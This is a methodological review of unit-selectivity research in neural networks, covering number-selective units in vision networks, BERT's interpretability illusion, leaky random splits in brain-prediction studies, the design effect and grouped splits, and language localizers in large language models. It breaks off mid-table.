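Zhang and Wu's explanation for the falling count is incomplete. At p < 0.01, 1% of units would pass a test by chance, whether there are 7 images per combination or 80. Testing more units raises the number of false positives but not their percentage. Chance accounts for roughly 376 of the 37,632 units, about a tenth of the 3,601 that Nasr and colleagues found. One reviewer put the false positives at 1% of the selective units, but the 1% applies to all the units tested. Chance also cannot explain a count of zero, because chance alone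 would produce more selective units than that.

The count can reach zero because a unit must also show no significant effect of stimulus set and no interaction, and a larger sample makes even tiny effects significant. Suppose stimulus set accounts for 1% of the variance in a unit's response that number does not explain. An ANOVA at the 1% level would miss this effect about 84% of the time with 7 images per combination, 41% of the time with 20, and less than 0.1% of the time with 80. The unit would usually count as number-selective in the original experiment and almost never in the largest samples, although its response to number had not changed.

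Total edge length is one property that could have this effect. A dot of radius 7 pixels has a circumference of 44 pixels, so in the standard set the total edge length rises from 44 pixels for one dot to about 1,320 for thirty. In the first control set, it rises from 123 to 673 pixels if the dots are equal circles. Because the rates differ, a unit that responds to edge length should produce an interaction between number and stimulus set, which a small sample can easily miss.

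A small stimulus sample can cause non-replication in two ways. It makes selectivity scores noisy, as in the earlier example of regression to the mean, and it hides a unit's responses to other properties. The second problem seems more important here. Zhang and Wu's data are good evidence that almost no unit in the object-recognition network responds to number alone, but they do not show that the units' responses to number were due to chance.

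One reviewer pointed out that the paper gave no effect sizes, such as the share of each unit's variance that number explains. With effect sizes for both number and stimulus set, a reader could distinguish units that respond mostly to number from units that barely respond to it.

### Untrained networks as evidence for emergence

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported number-selective units in untrained networks and drew the opposite conclusion. For *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they randomly permuted the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known object-recognition network, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three stimulus sets. They published the full study in 2021 as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*. A summary from KAIST, the Korean university where they work, presents the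 work as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the statistical complexity of feedforward wiring, without any learning.

Permuted and random weights are slightly different controls. Drawing new random weights, as Zhang and Wu did, removes everything the network learned. Permuting the trained weights destroys the learned filters but keeps the distribution of weight values. Both controls keep the architecture, including the convolutions and any pooling layers (which summarise small regions of the image). If a finding appeared with permuted weights but not with new random ones, the distribution of the weights would be the likely cause. Number-selective units appear with both, which leaves the architecture, the images and the criterion as possible causes.

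Hannagan et al. (2017) had already proposed that random wiring could be enough to represent numbers. In their theory, a network repeatedly passes a pattern of activity through the same random connections, and each successive pattern stands for the next number.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes a simpler mechanism proposed for the untrained networks, in which a number-selective unit can result from a weighted sum of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. As an illustration, suppose one unit responds to n dots with n/(n + 4), which rises quickly and then levels off, and another with 1 − n/30, which falls steadily. Their sum is 1.17 for one dot, peaks at 1.40 around seven dots and drops to 0.88 for thirty. A unit that adds the two would prefer seven dots, and different weights would move the peak. At least one of the responses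 has to be curved, because two straight lines add up to another straight line, which has its highest value at one end.

Nasr and colleagues had argued against such a mechanism in their trained network. They found that only 0.5% of the units in the last layer, and 0.9% and 2.3% in the two layers before it, were "summation units", whose responses rise or fall steadily with number. Setting all of these to zero left the tuned units essentially unchanged. However, they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it passed the ANOVA criterion. A unit whose response rises with number but also depends on dot size would fail the criterion, so it would have stayed active when they zeroed the others. The experiment therefore does not rule out the mechanism.

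Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, later tested an untrained version of their own network. They used 600 images with 0 to 4 dots, 40 for each combination of number and set. In the trained network, 10.47% of units were number-selective, compared with an average of 16.91% in the untrained network over 100 repetitions, each with new random weights and new images.

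In Nasr and Nieder's trained network, the share of number-selective units stayed at about 10% with 40 images per combination, whereas in Zhang and Wu's it fell to about 2% with 20. The two results are hard to compare. Nasr and Nieder's main test covered only 0 to 4 dots, although the share was similar (9.3%) when they extended the range to 30. They also included an empty image, which was the same in all three stimulus sets. To make the response to it vary, they added random noise to the output of every convolutional unit, which makes small effects of stimulus set harder to detect.

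Nasr and Nieder considered number coding in the untrained network less mature. Its units preferred the lowest and highest numbers more often, and their responses were far more variable, with an average standard error of the normalised response of 0.35, against 0.043 in the trained network. These differences suggest that training changes the tuning. But the untrained network had the larger share of selective units in both this experiment and Zhang and Wu's, so the share alone cannot support the original claim that number detectors are a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

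### Chance, architecture or number

New images can help distinguish between the two explanations for the results in untrained networks. Units that passed by chance should mostly fail on new images, whereas units whose tuning comes from the architecture and the images should pass again. Units that respond to number in the abstract should also pass again, so distinguishing this third explanation from the second requires images of something other than dots.

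| Explanation | New dot images of the same kind | New objects and scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error | About 1% of the units pass again, and their preferred numbers change | The same |
| Tuning to a visual property that varies with number | Many units pass again and keep their preferred numbers | Units keep their tuning only if the property still varies with number |
| Tuning to number itself | Many units pass again and keep their preferred numbers | Units keep their tuning |

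Some of the best-known results in the dispute do not distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and Wu considered the 12.8% in their untrained network absurd and took it as a sign that the test was flawed, but one would also expect a share well above 1% if the architecture produced the tuning. The fall to zero in large samples is evidence against pure number units, but it is little evidence for or against the other two explanations.

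The average over 100 untrained networks is more informative. All units in a network receive the same images, so their errors are related, and one unrepresentative set of images could produce far more than 1% false positives. This should average out over 100 repetitions, so a share of 16.91% is strong evidence that something besides sampling error makes the units respond differently to different numbers of dots. Part of the effect may be trivial, since about a third of the selective units preferred the empty image, and a unit can respond differently to an empty image and one with dots without encoding number.

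This average still does not show that any particular unit is reproducible, because every repetition used new weights. A split-half test on one fixed network would check this directly by counting the units that pass on both halves with the same preferred number. The published tuning curves cannot replace this test, because Nasr and colleagues used the same images to determine each unit's preferred number and to draw its curve. Even a unit with random responses would therefore peak at its preferred number.

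Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the trained network's selective units, then tested it on new images with some of those units silenced. Silencing the units that preferred the empty image made the classifier worse at recognising empty images, while silencing the same number of other selective units did not. For each number from one to four, silencing the units that preferred it caused a similar loss specific to that number. If the preferred numbers had been accidents of the first images, the losses should not have matched them. This is good evidence against the sampling-error explanation, at least for trained units and very small numbers.

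The two sides may also mean different things by "selective." Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as selective if its responses to 336 images showed an effect of number and no detectable effect of stimulus set. Zhang and Wu used the same criterion but expected units to keep meeting it as the sample grew, which in practice requires that a unit not depend on stimulus set even slightly. A unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to dot size is selective only in the first sense. Hardly any biological neurons would be likely to meet the stricter standard if tested with enough images.

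### Everyday objects and the role of single units

Researchers have recently focused mostly on whether number tuning extends beyond dots and whether a network needs the tuned units. Truong, Noei and Karami (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the second question with representational similarity analysis, which compares how alike pairs of stimuli are in a network's activations with how alike they are in behaviour or brain activity. The standard version gives every unit equal weight, so they first pruned the network to the units most relevant to behaviour. They found that number-detector units were not critical to how the whole population represents number.

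This does not contradict the silencing experiment. Nasr and Nieder's classifier had learned to rely on the selective units, so removing some of them was bound to lower its performance if they were informative. Truong and colleagues examined whether the population's representation depends on those units.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), replaced the dots with computer-generated pictures of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts. They suspected earlier networks might have failed on number only because dot displays look nothing like the photographs used in training. They adapted Nasr and colleagues' architecture and trained networks on object recognition, number, or both, using the original 16 numbers. One test set showed the objects from training, a second showed those objects without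 shrinking them as their number increased, and a third showed ten new kinds of object.

With 16,000 test images, very few of the 37,632 units in the last layer were number-selective:

| Training | Number-selective units | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object recognition | 147 | 0.39% |
| Object recognition and number | 71 | 0.19% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |

All three shares are below the 1% that the test for number would produce by chance, so the conditions on stimulus set must again have removed most of the units. The ranking is also the reverse of what a measure of number sense should give. The network trained only on objects had the most selective units, yet number was hard to decode from any of its layers. Decoding worked much better in the networks trained on number. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.64 to 0.69 on familiar objects and about 0.54 across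 the other two sets of images, with the lowest scores on new objects. Choosing among 16 numbers at random would give about 0.06.

Brandes and colleagues suggest that these networks represent number in a pattern of activity across many units, as the NeurIPS reviewer had proposed. This fits their results, since the networks generalise to some extent while almost no single unit passes the criterion. But the ANOVA used so many images that it would also reject a unit that was strongly tuned to number but responded slightly more to bottles. The experiment shows that a network can report number without units that respond to number alone, but it does not establish how many of its units are mostly tuned to number.

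A 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, described by Brandes and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether dot-selective units generalise. Units chosen with dot displays did not allow number to be decoded above chance from realistic images, as expected from the table above if the units follow a visual property of the dots. Excluding these units improved decoding from the rest of the network, which had learned only to recognise objects. This seems to conflict with Brandes and colleagues' own result for a network trained on objects. Brandes and colleagues point out that the earlier study used six widely spaced numbers and theirs used sixteen close together, which may have made their task too hard for the object network's information about number.

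## Splits by corpus, word and context, 2021 to 2026

Oikarinen and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate a unit's label on inputs that weren't used to produce it. Random halves of a stimulus set meet that condition, but the two halves can still contain closely related inputs. If 50 sentences share a template, a random split puts about 25 in each half. A unit that responds to the template's wording then scores well on both halves, and a researcher may mistake this for a response to the concept. A grouped split puts all 50 sentences in the same half, so a response to that template no longer raises the score on the other half.

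### One neuron, four corpora

The best-known example splits the data by corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. They recorded the 768 values that the final layer produces for a special token at the start of each input. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

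In the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set of sentences looks like good evidence for a label, but the label would be different for each corpus.

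To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one corpus. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 values), and some contained ten random sentences. The annotators knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

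| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences in a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns within a corpus were therefore mostly real, but the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. The random directions are just as troubling for anyone who names single neurons. Their top sentences looked as coherent as a neuron's, though nobody would expect a random weighted sum to be one of the network's concepts.

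### Why the concept changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier predicted a sentence's corpus from its 768 activation values with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

The second cause explains why the top sentences have anything in common at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

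- A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of mathematical sentences, with no direction along which they become more common.

They tested this by comparing two sets of similarities: those among a direction's top ten sentences, and those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern (average score 0.026) than for directions without one (0.010, p = 0.0004). This supports the idea that annotators were mostly seeing clusters. When each corpus was analysed separately, the difference was significant at the 5% level only for the Quora questions and the novels.

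A few odd sentences also supplied many of the top activations. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 of the 768 lists. But odd sentences do not fully explain the illusion, which remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of questions.

The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6, so some of the patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

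Neuron 221 may respond to questions about songs even if its top ten sentences in another corpus are about something else. A corpus without any such questions would still produce a top ten, made up of whatever sentences activated the neuron most. In that case, the activations in the second corpus should be lower. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations between corpora and found that only 38% of the pairs overlapped. In the other 62%, every top ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top ten sentence from the other. A change in the top ten therefore cannot by itself refute a label. A better test would collect sentences about songs from several corpora and measure the neuron's selectivity for them in each.

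Bolukbasi and colleagues ran one test that did not depend on top-ten lists. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal parts, and checked whether the count of a given word rose or fell steadily from one part to the next. They tested 915 words that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. By chance, 1.7% of the word–neuron pairs would show a steady trend. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% did, but only 1.6% had the same trend in all four.

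That 1.6% is evidence of real global directions, since the share would be about 0.06% if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated. Still, only 5% to 7% of the pairs with a trend in one corpus had the same trend in all four. Some of this loss must be sampling error, since a word with 100 occurrences has only about 20 in each part. A random split within each corpus would show how many trends disappear when the source stays the same, and so how much of the loss comes from the change of corpus.

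### Leakage in predictions of brain activity

The clearest evidence of how random splits can affect results comes from research that predicts brain responses and does not test unit selectivity. Researchers often use a language model's activations to predict how a person's brain responds to the same text. They fit a regression on some of the sentences and measure how well it predicts the responses to the rest. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way and reported that the 48-layer GPT2-XL explained all of the explainable variance in one dataset.

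*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from that study. The main dataset came from two experiments in which people in an fMRI scanner read short passages, one sentence at a time. One experiment had 96 passages of four sentences, and the other had 72 passages of three or four. The original analysis used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test parts regardless of passage, so the regression could train on three sentences from a passage and be tested on the fourth. A contiguous split keeps each passage in one part.

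Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about the words. It gives every sentence its own coordinate, then blurs the coordinates within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences have similar representations and different passages have unrelated ones. This baseline cannot predict anything with contiguous splits, but with shuffled splits it predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

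The type of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked best. The early and late layers gave the best predictions with shuffled splits, and the middle layers did with contiguous splits. Across layers, scores from the two types of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments, so a leaky split can reverse a comparison as well as inflate a score.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 45 models and several ways of pooling activations over tokens. Much of the team and all three datasets are the same, so this is not an independent replication. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses better than the baseline, but two of the best-known results from 2021 disappeared. Models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage, and among models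 that use context, those better at predicting the next word were not reliably better at predicting brain responses.

Hadidi and colleagues also examined why GPT2-XL predicts brain responses even with random weights. A simple model of position (where a sentence or word falls in its text) and word rate (such as the number of words in a sentence) accounted for more than 98% of the variance that the untrained network explained. According to the earlier paper, the activation function in the first block gives each token's activations a positive average, so their sum over tokens grows with sentence length. Position enters through the vectors that GPT-2 adds to mark each token's place. Even a unit with random weights can therefore appear selective if one class of sentences is longer than the other.

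We can infer little about networks from how much the scores were inflated. fMRI signals change slowly, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the text is about, and a network's activations do not drift in this way. Hadidi and colleagues add that sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in language, and that the two effects cannot be separated in these datasets. The flaw in the split also applies to units, because a method can succeed by recognising the group when related items are on both sides.

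Nastase (2025), in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but warned against applying it to the whole field. He named many studies that already used contiguous splits, and larger datasets in which better next-word prediction went with better brain prediction. Hadidi and colleagues' published paper supports his point about contiguous splits, since only one of the 28 studies it reviewed that used other datasets had shuffled the data. They also found that only one of the eight studies with shuffled splits had clearly reported the shuffling.

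Nastase also recommended stricter tests, including training and test sets with no words in common, stimuli from an entirely separate source, and resetting the model's context at the boundary between parts. Resetting the context matters for units because when a network processes a passage as continuous text, its activations for the third sentence also depend on the first two. A random split could then put a sentence in half B whose activations partly reflect text from half A.

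### The design effect

The loss of information from related sentences can be calculated. Suppose a stimulus set has k templates with m sentences each, and a unit's activation for sentence i in template j is

aᵢⱼ = μ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where t is the template's effect and e is the remaining variation. Let ρ be the share of the total variance V that is due to templates, which is also the correlation between two sentences from the same template. The variance of the unit's mean activation is then

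(V / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the sentences were independent, the formula would give V / km. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, a term from survey research, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would carry the same information.

A set of 1,000 sentences from 20 templates has 50 sentences per template (m = 50). With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the set is as informative as about 64 independent sentences (1,000 / 15.7). Writing more sentences with the same templates adds little information.

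| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Equivalent independent sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The true standard error is about 4 (√15.7) times the standard error calculated as if sentences were independent. Suppose ten of the 20 templates express a concept, the other ten do not, and no unit is selective for it. About half of the units would still appear selective in a t-test on the 1,000 sentences at the 1% level.

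A random split would not expose the error, because all 20 templates appear in both halves. In the table below, the rows with true effects use a standard deviation of 0.316 for the units' true d values, as in the earlier example of regression to the mean. The last column shows how selective the chosen units would be, on average, on sentences from new templates.

| Split | True effects | Correlation between halves | Top 1% on A: average d on A | The same units: average d on B | On new templates |
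| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | none | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Grouped by template | none | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | standard deviation 0.316 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Grouped by template | standard deviation 0.316 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Even when no units are selective, the random split gives a reliability of 0.91 and a held-out d of 0.62, which most researchers would accept as a successful replication.

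Units differ in ρ. In a set built from templates, a unit that responds to punctuation or sentence length may have a ρ close to 1, and its t then varies far more than it should. Ranking units by t therefore tends to put such units at the top.

The calculation is different when each template supplies both sentences of a pair, as in template-built grammar benchmarks. Subtracting a unit's response to one sentence from its response to the other cancels the template's overall effect. The size of the difference still varies between templates, so ρ should be calculated from the differences.

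### The grouped split, step by step

1. Write down the claim and choose the grouping variable from it. The groups should be the things over which the claim is supposed to generalise.
2. Put near-duplicates and paraphrases in the same group, and feed each group to the network separately so that no context carries over.
3. Assign whole groups to halves A and B at random, with both classes in each half and a similar number of items.
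4. Choose units on A and measure them on B, then swap the halves.
5. Repeat over many assignments and average. The results are not independent, because every assignment reuses the same groups.
6. Run random splits with halves of the same size, and report both results and the gap between them.
7. For the shuffled-label null, reassign labels to whole groups. If each template contains both classes, swap the two labels throughout a template or leave them all alone.

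The last step is easy to get wrong. In the example above, shuffling labels sentence by sentence would mix both labels within every template and bring the correlation between halves close to 0, so the 0.91 would look impressive by comparison. Shuffling the labels of whole templates while still splitting the sentences at random would give about 0.91 again, which shows that the agreement comes from the templates.

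The appropriate grouping variable depends on what the researcher wants to say about the unit:

| Claim about the unit | Items to keep together |
| --- | --- |
| It responds to a topic, whichever words express it | Sentences with the same topic word |
| It responds to one meaning of an ambiguous word | Sentences with the same word, with synonyms in the other half |
| It responds to a grammatical rule | Sentences from the same template |
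| It responds to what a sentence says, wherever it appears | Sentences from the same passage |
| It responds to a number, however it is written | Items in the same format, such as digits or number words |
| It responds to a concept in English text in general | Sentences from the same source |

Splitting data by one grouping can still allow leakage through another. In the main brain dataset, each of the two experiments had its own 24 topics, with four passages per topic in one experiment and three in the other. Hadidi and colleagues let a topic appear in both training and test data. This made good use of a small dataset, but it does not test whether the predictions extend to new topics.

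If a claim covers two variables, the researcher has to split the data on both. For example, 10 words in 100 templates give 1,000 sentences. Half A can contain five of the words in 50 of the templates, and half B the other five words in the other 50 templates. Each half then has 250 sentences, and the researcher has to discard the remaining 500 because each shares a word with one half and a template with the other.

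### Few groups

A grouped split can also make a real finding look unreliable. In the example with true effects, the correlation between halves was only 0.44, partly because each half had just five templates per class. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is valid here because the halves share no templates, raises it to 0.61 for the full set. Held-out d fell from 1.05 with the random split to 0.56 with the grouped split. The drop from 1.05 to 0.65 is inflation that the grouped split removed, and the rest arises because five templates per class identify the best units less accurately than ten.

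Leaving out fewer groups at a time reduces the second part. If the researcher chooses units on nine templates per class, measures them on the tenth and repeats this for every template, the average held-out d in the example rises back to 0.65. Each measurement is very noisy, so only the average is useful.

No procedure helps much when there are very few groups. There are only three ways to divide four corpora into two pairs. With three templates per class, there are 20 ways to assign the labels to templates, so a one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. The only real remedy is to collect more groups. Because of the design effect, a new template adds much more information than another 50 sentences from an old one.

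### When a random split is enough

Researchers can object that a grouped split tests a broader claim than they made. Someone who wants to detect questions about songs on Quora needs a unit that works on Quora, and its behaviour on Wikipedia is irrelevant. Such a unit represents what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a dataset-level concept, which is a real property of the network within that dataset. For some claims, a split by word is impossible. If a unit supposedly responds to one proper name, one half would contain no examples of that name.

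The objection also has a statistical version. Hadidi and colleagues report Kauf and colleagues' argument that shuffled splits let the training data cover more meanings, so a poor score on a held-out passage may only show that the training data contained nothing similar. This argument applies more strongly to a regression with 1,600 inputs than to a selectivity score, where the only fitting is the choice of units.

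I think the objection is right about what authors may claim, but it usually doesn't justify what they wrote. A random split of sentences from 20 templates supports a claim about new sentences from those templates, but few papers state the claim that narrowly. Most describe the result as a unit for negation or for past tense. If researchers report both splits, they can keep a narrow claim that passed the random split, and readers can see whether the broader name is justified.

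### Word form and word sense

Grouping by word matters because a network's units can respond to a word's form regardless of its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared the influence of form and meaning directly in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. Researchers often find that one neuron responds to seemingly unrelated concepts, and a common explanation is that the network has more concepts than neurons and has to compress them. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that a neuron active for both a financial bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank" itself.

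They took 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses from SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Every sense had between 5 and 15 sentences, with an average of about 10. For each sentence, they recorded the MLP neurons at the target word, then measured how similar the activations were for four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
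| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (finance) twice | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs with the same word and different meanings were more similar than pairs with different words and the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

R_lex = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

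where each S is the average similarity of the pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. If sharing a word adds W to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, and the two simply add up, then R_lex = (W − M) / (W + M). In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so a shared word adds about 6.5 times as much as a shared meaning at the start and 1.8 times as much at the end. The average for the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, is 0.45, or a ratio of about 2.6.

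These ratios probably overstate the role of word form somewhat, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the network does more than inherit word identity from its input, though the main result does not depend on this. The evidence for this argument is weak in GPT-2, where R_lex is 0.71 for the raw token embeddings and 0.74 in the first layer, then lower in every later layer.

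To classify single neurons, they defined a sense selectivity index (SSI), the absolute value of Cohen's d between a neuron's activations for two senses of one word. Since both sets of activations come from the same word, word form cannot produce a high score. They called a neuron sense-selective if its SSI was above 2, and sense-blind if its SSI was below 0.5 and its activation was above the median. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer of the four smaller models for which they give full results.

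With so few sentences, both labels are uncertain for any particular neuron. If activations are normally distributed, about a quarter of neurons with a true d of 0.8 would score below 0.5 with ten sentences per sense. About 1.3% of neurons with no preference would score above 2 with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% would with ten. A split-half test of the index would show how many of the sense-selective neurons are reproducible.

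Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense from each group of neurons, leaving out one sentence at a time. Accuracy was 91% with sense-selective neurons, 69% with random neurons and 42% with sense-blind ones. If the left-out sentence was also used to select the neurons, the 91% is too high, for the reason Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated with voxels. The 42% may be a similar artefact. When a neuron's average activation over all sentences is the same for both senses, leaving out a sentence with a high activation lowers the average for its sense, so a classifier tends to assign that sentence to the other sense.

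The gap was much smaller on another dataset of 20 ambiguous words, where sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 gave 89.8% accuracy and sense-blind neurons gave 83.6%. Neurons that barely distinguish two senses individually can evidently distinguish them quite well as a group.

Ait Hou and Hwa also silenced neurons by replacing their activations with their averages, then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Silencing the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other sense, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Silencing random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than the changes random neurons can produce.

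Researchers need two kinds of stimuli to tell whether a "financial institution" unit responds to that meaning or just to the word "bank". Sentences with words such as "lender", kept out of the half used to choose the unit, test whether it responds to the meaning when "bank" is absent. Sentences about river banks test whether it still responds to the word when the meaning is different. If the stimulus set contains only financial uses of "bank", no split can supply the river-bank sentences.

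## Language and syntax units in large language models, 2024 to 2026

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by its responses rather than its location. They show a person sentences and lists of non-words, then select the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. This kind of contrast is called a localizer. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied localizers to language models, and other groups have since used them to look for units that respond to grammatical rules or to other people's beliefs. One of these studies contains the clearest split-half result for language models so far, and several also measured the effect of switching off the selected units.

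### The language localizer

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words described earlier, which come from brain-imaging experiments. They ranked every unit in a model by Welch's t and called the top 1% its language network. They located these units in 18 models and switched them off (ablated them) in 10.

Ablating language units severely disrupted text generation. Intact models continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but Mistral-7B repeatedly produced "fool" without its language units. With the same number of random units ablated instead, four of the five models shown still gave the usual ending, and the fifth wrote "lamb" instead of "dog". Ablating even the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks (Cohen's d = 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units).

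The researchers also tested the chosen units on new sentences and non-words. To separate vocabulary from grammar, they added scrambled real words and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have made-up content words. The average response across conditions resembled that of the brain's language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. The units also responded more to natural language than to equations, C++ code or random characters.

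This is held-out selectivity for the set of units as a whole. It does not show that selecting units with other sentences would give the same set, although chance alone would produce little apparent selectivity with 240 stimuli per condition. By the formula in the earlier example of regression to the mean, the top 1% of units with no real preference would have an average d of only 0.24. The random-unit control and the test on new stimuli both use trained networks, so neither measures how much of the selectivity depends on learning.

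AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested two other localizers, with mixed results. One contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and ablating the units it selected had the expected effects in only three of ten models. The other contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps, and ablation had the expected effects in four of ten. The story localizer has just 10 items per condition. With so few items, even if no unit had a real preference, the top 1% would have an average d of about 1.2 by chance, so the localizer may have selected many of the wrong units. Its failures in the other six models are therefore weak evidence that those models lack units for reasoning about beliefs.

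### Sixty-seven grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same method in the split-half test of grammatical phenomena described earlier. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on sentence pairs from BLiMP, an automatically generated benchmark. Averaged over the models, the overlap between the top-1% sets from the two halves ranged from 62.99% to 95.45%, with a median of 82%.

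An overlap of 82% is very high for such a strict cut-off. If the scores on the two halves followed a joint normal distribution, it would require a correlation of about 0.985 between them. The overlaps were similar for the top 0.5% and the top 5%, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

The number of units may overstate the number of separate findings. A coordinate of the residual stream can keep much of its value from one layer to the next, so the 860 units chosen in Llama-3.2-3B could include the same coordinate at many layers.

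Kryvosheieva and colleagues also divided the pairs into five parts of 200 and counted the units that were in the top 1% on all five. These units made up between 21.08% and 83.69% of the chosen set, with a median of 51%. They describe these scores as slightly lower than the two-fold ones, but the two measures are not comparable, because a unit has to be chosen five times instead of twice. If a unit chosen on one part had an independent 82% chance of being chosen on each of the other four, only 45% would appear in all five. The observed median is higher than that, even though using smaller parts should reduce the overlap. Each phenomenon plausibly has a stable core of units, plus others near the cut-off that change with the sample.

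The method also worked in other languages. In Gemma, a multilingual model, the average two-fold overlap was 83% for English, 82% for Chinese and 66% for Russian.

### What reassigned labels can exclude

The shuffled-label null, which used only grammatical sentences, gave an overlap of 1.03%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue that this overlap would have been high if the units were responding to regularities in BLiMP's templates or had unusually large or variable activations.

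The control rules out outliers that would be chosen whatever the condition. However, Welch's t already divides by the variability of each unit's activations, so a unit with huge activations has no particular advantage. Almost any network and any sentences would give an overlap near 1% with randomly assigned labels, so the control is useful mainly as a check that no error in the analysis makes the halves agree.

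The control does not rule out surface cues that differ between the two conditions. Suppose every grammatical sentence for some phenomenon begins with "only" and every ungrammatical one begins with "even", as in "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A unit that responds to the word "only" would score highly on both halves but would not show up in the control, because all of the control sentences are grammatical and begin with "only". A better control would keep the difference in wording but make both sentences grammatical, for example by deleting "ever". If the same units scored highest, they would be responding to the wording.

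Some of the results count against simple cues of this kind. BLiMP has two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns. The ungrammatical sentence has the wrong form of the noun in the first test and the wrong determiner in the second. A unit that responded only to the form of the noun would separate the conditions in the first test but not the second. However, the sets of units selected in the two tests shared 86% of their members, the highest overlap between any two phenomena.

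### Agreement, other rules and odd words

If the chosen units respond to grammar, related grammatical phenomena should share more of them than unrelated ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared all 2,211 pairs of phenomena and found this mainly for agreement. The table gives the average overlap for the three types of agreement. An anaphor is a word such as "herself", which has to match the person it refers to.

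| Type of agreement | With the same type | With other types of agreement | With other grammatical phenomena |
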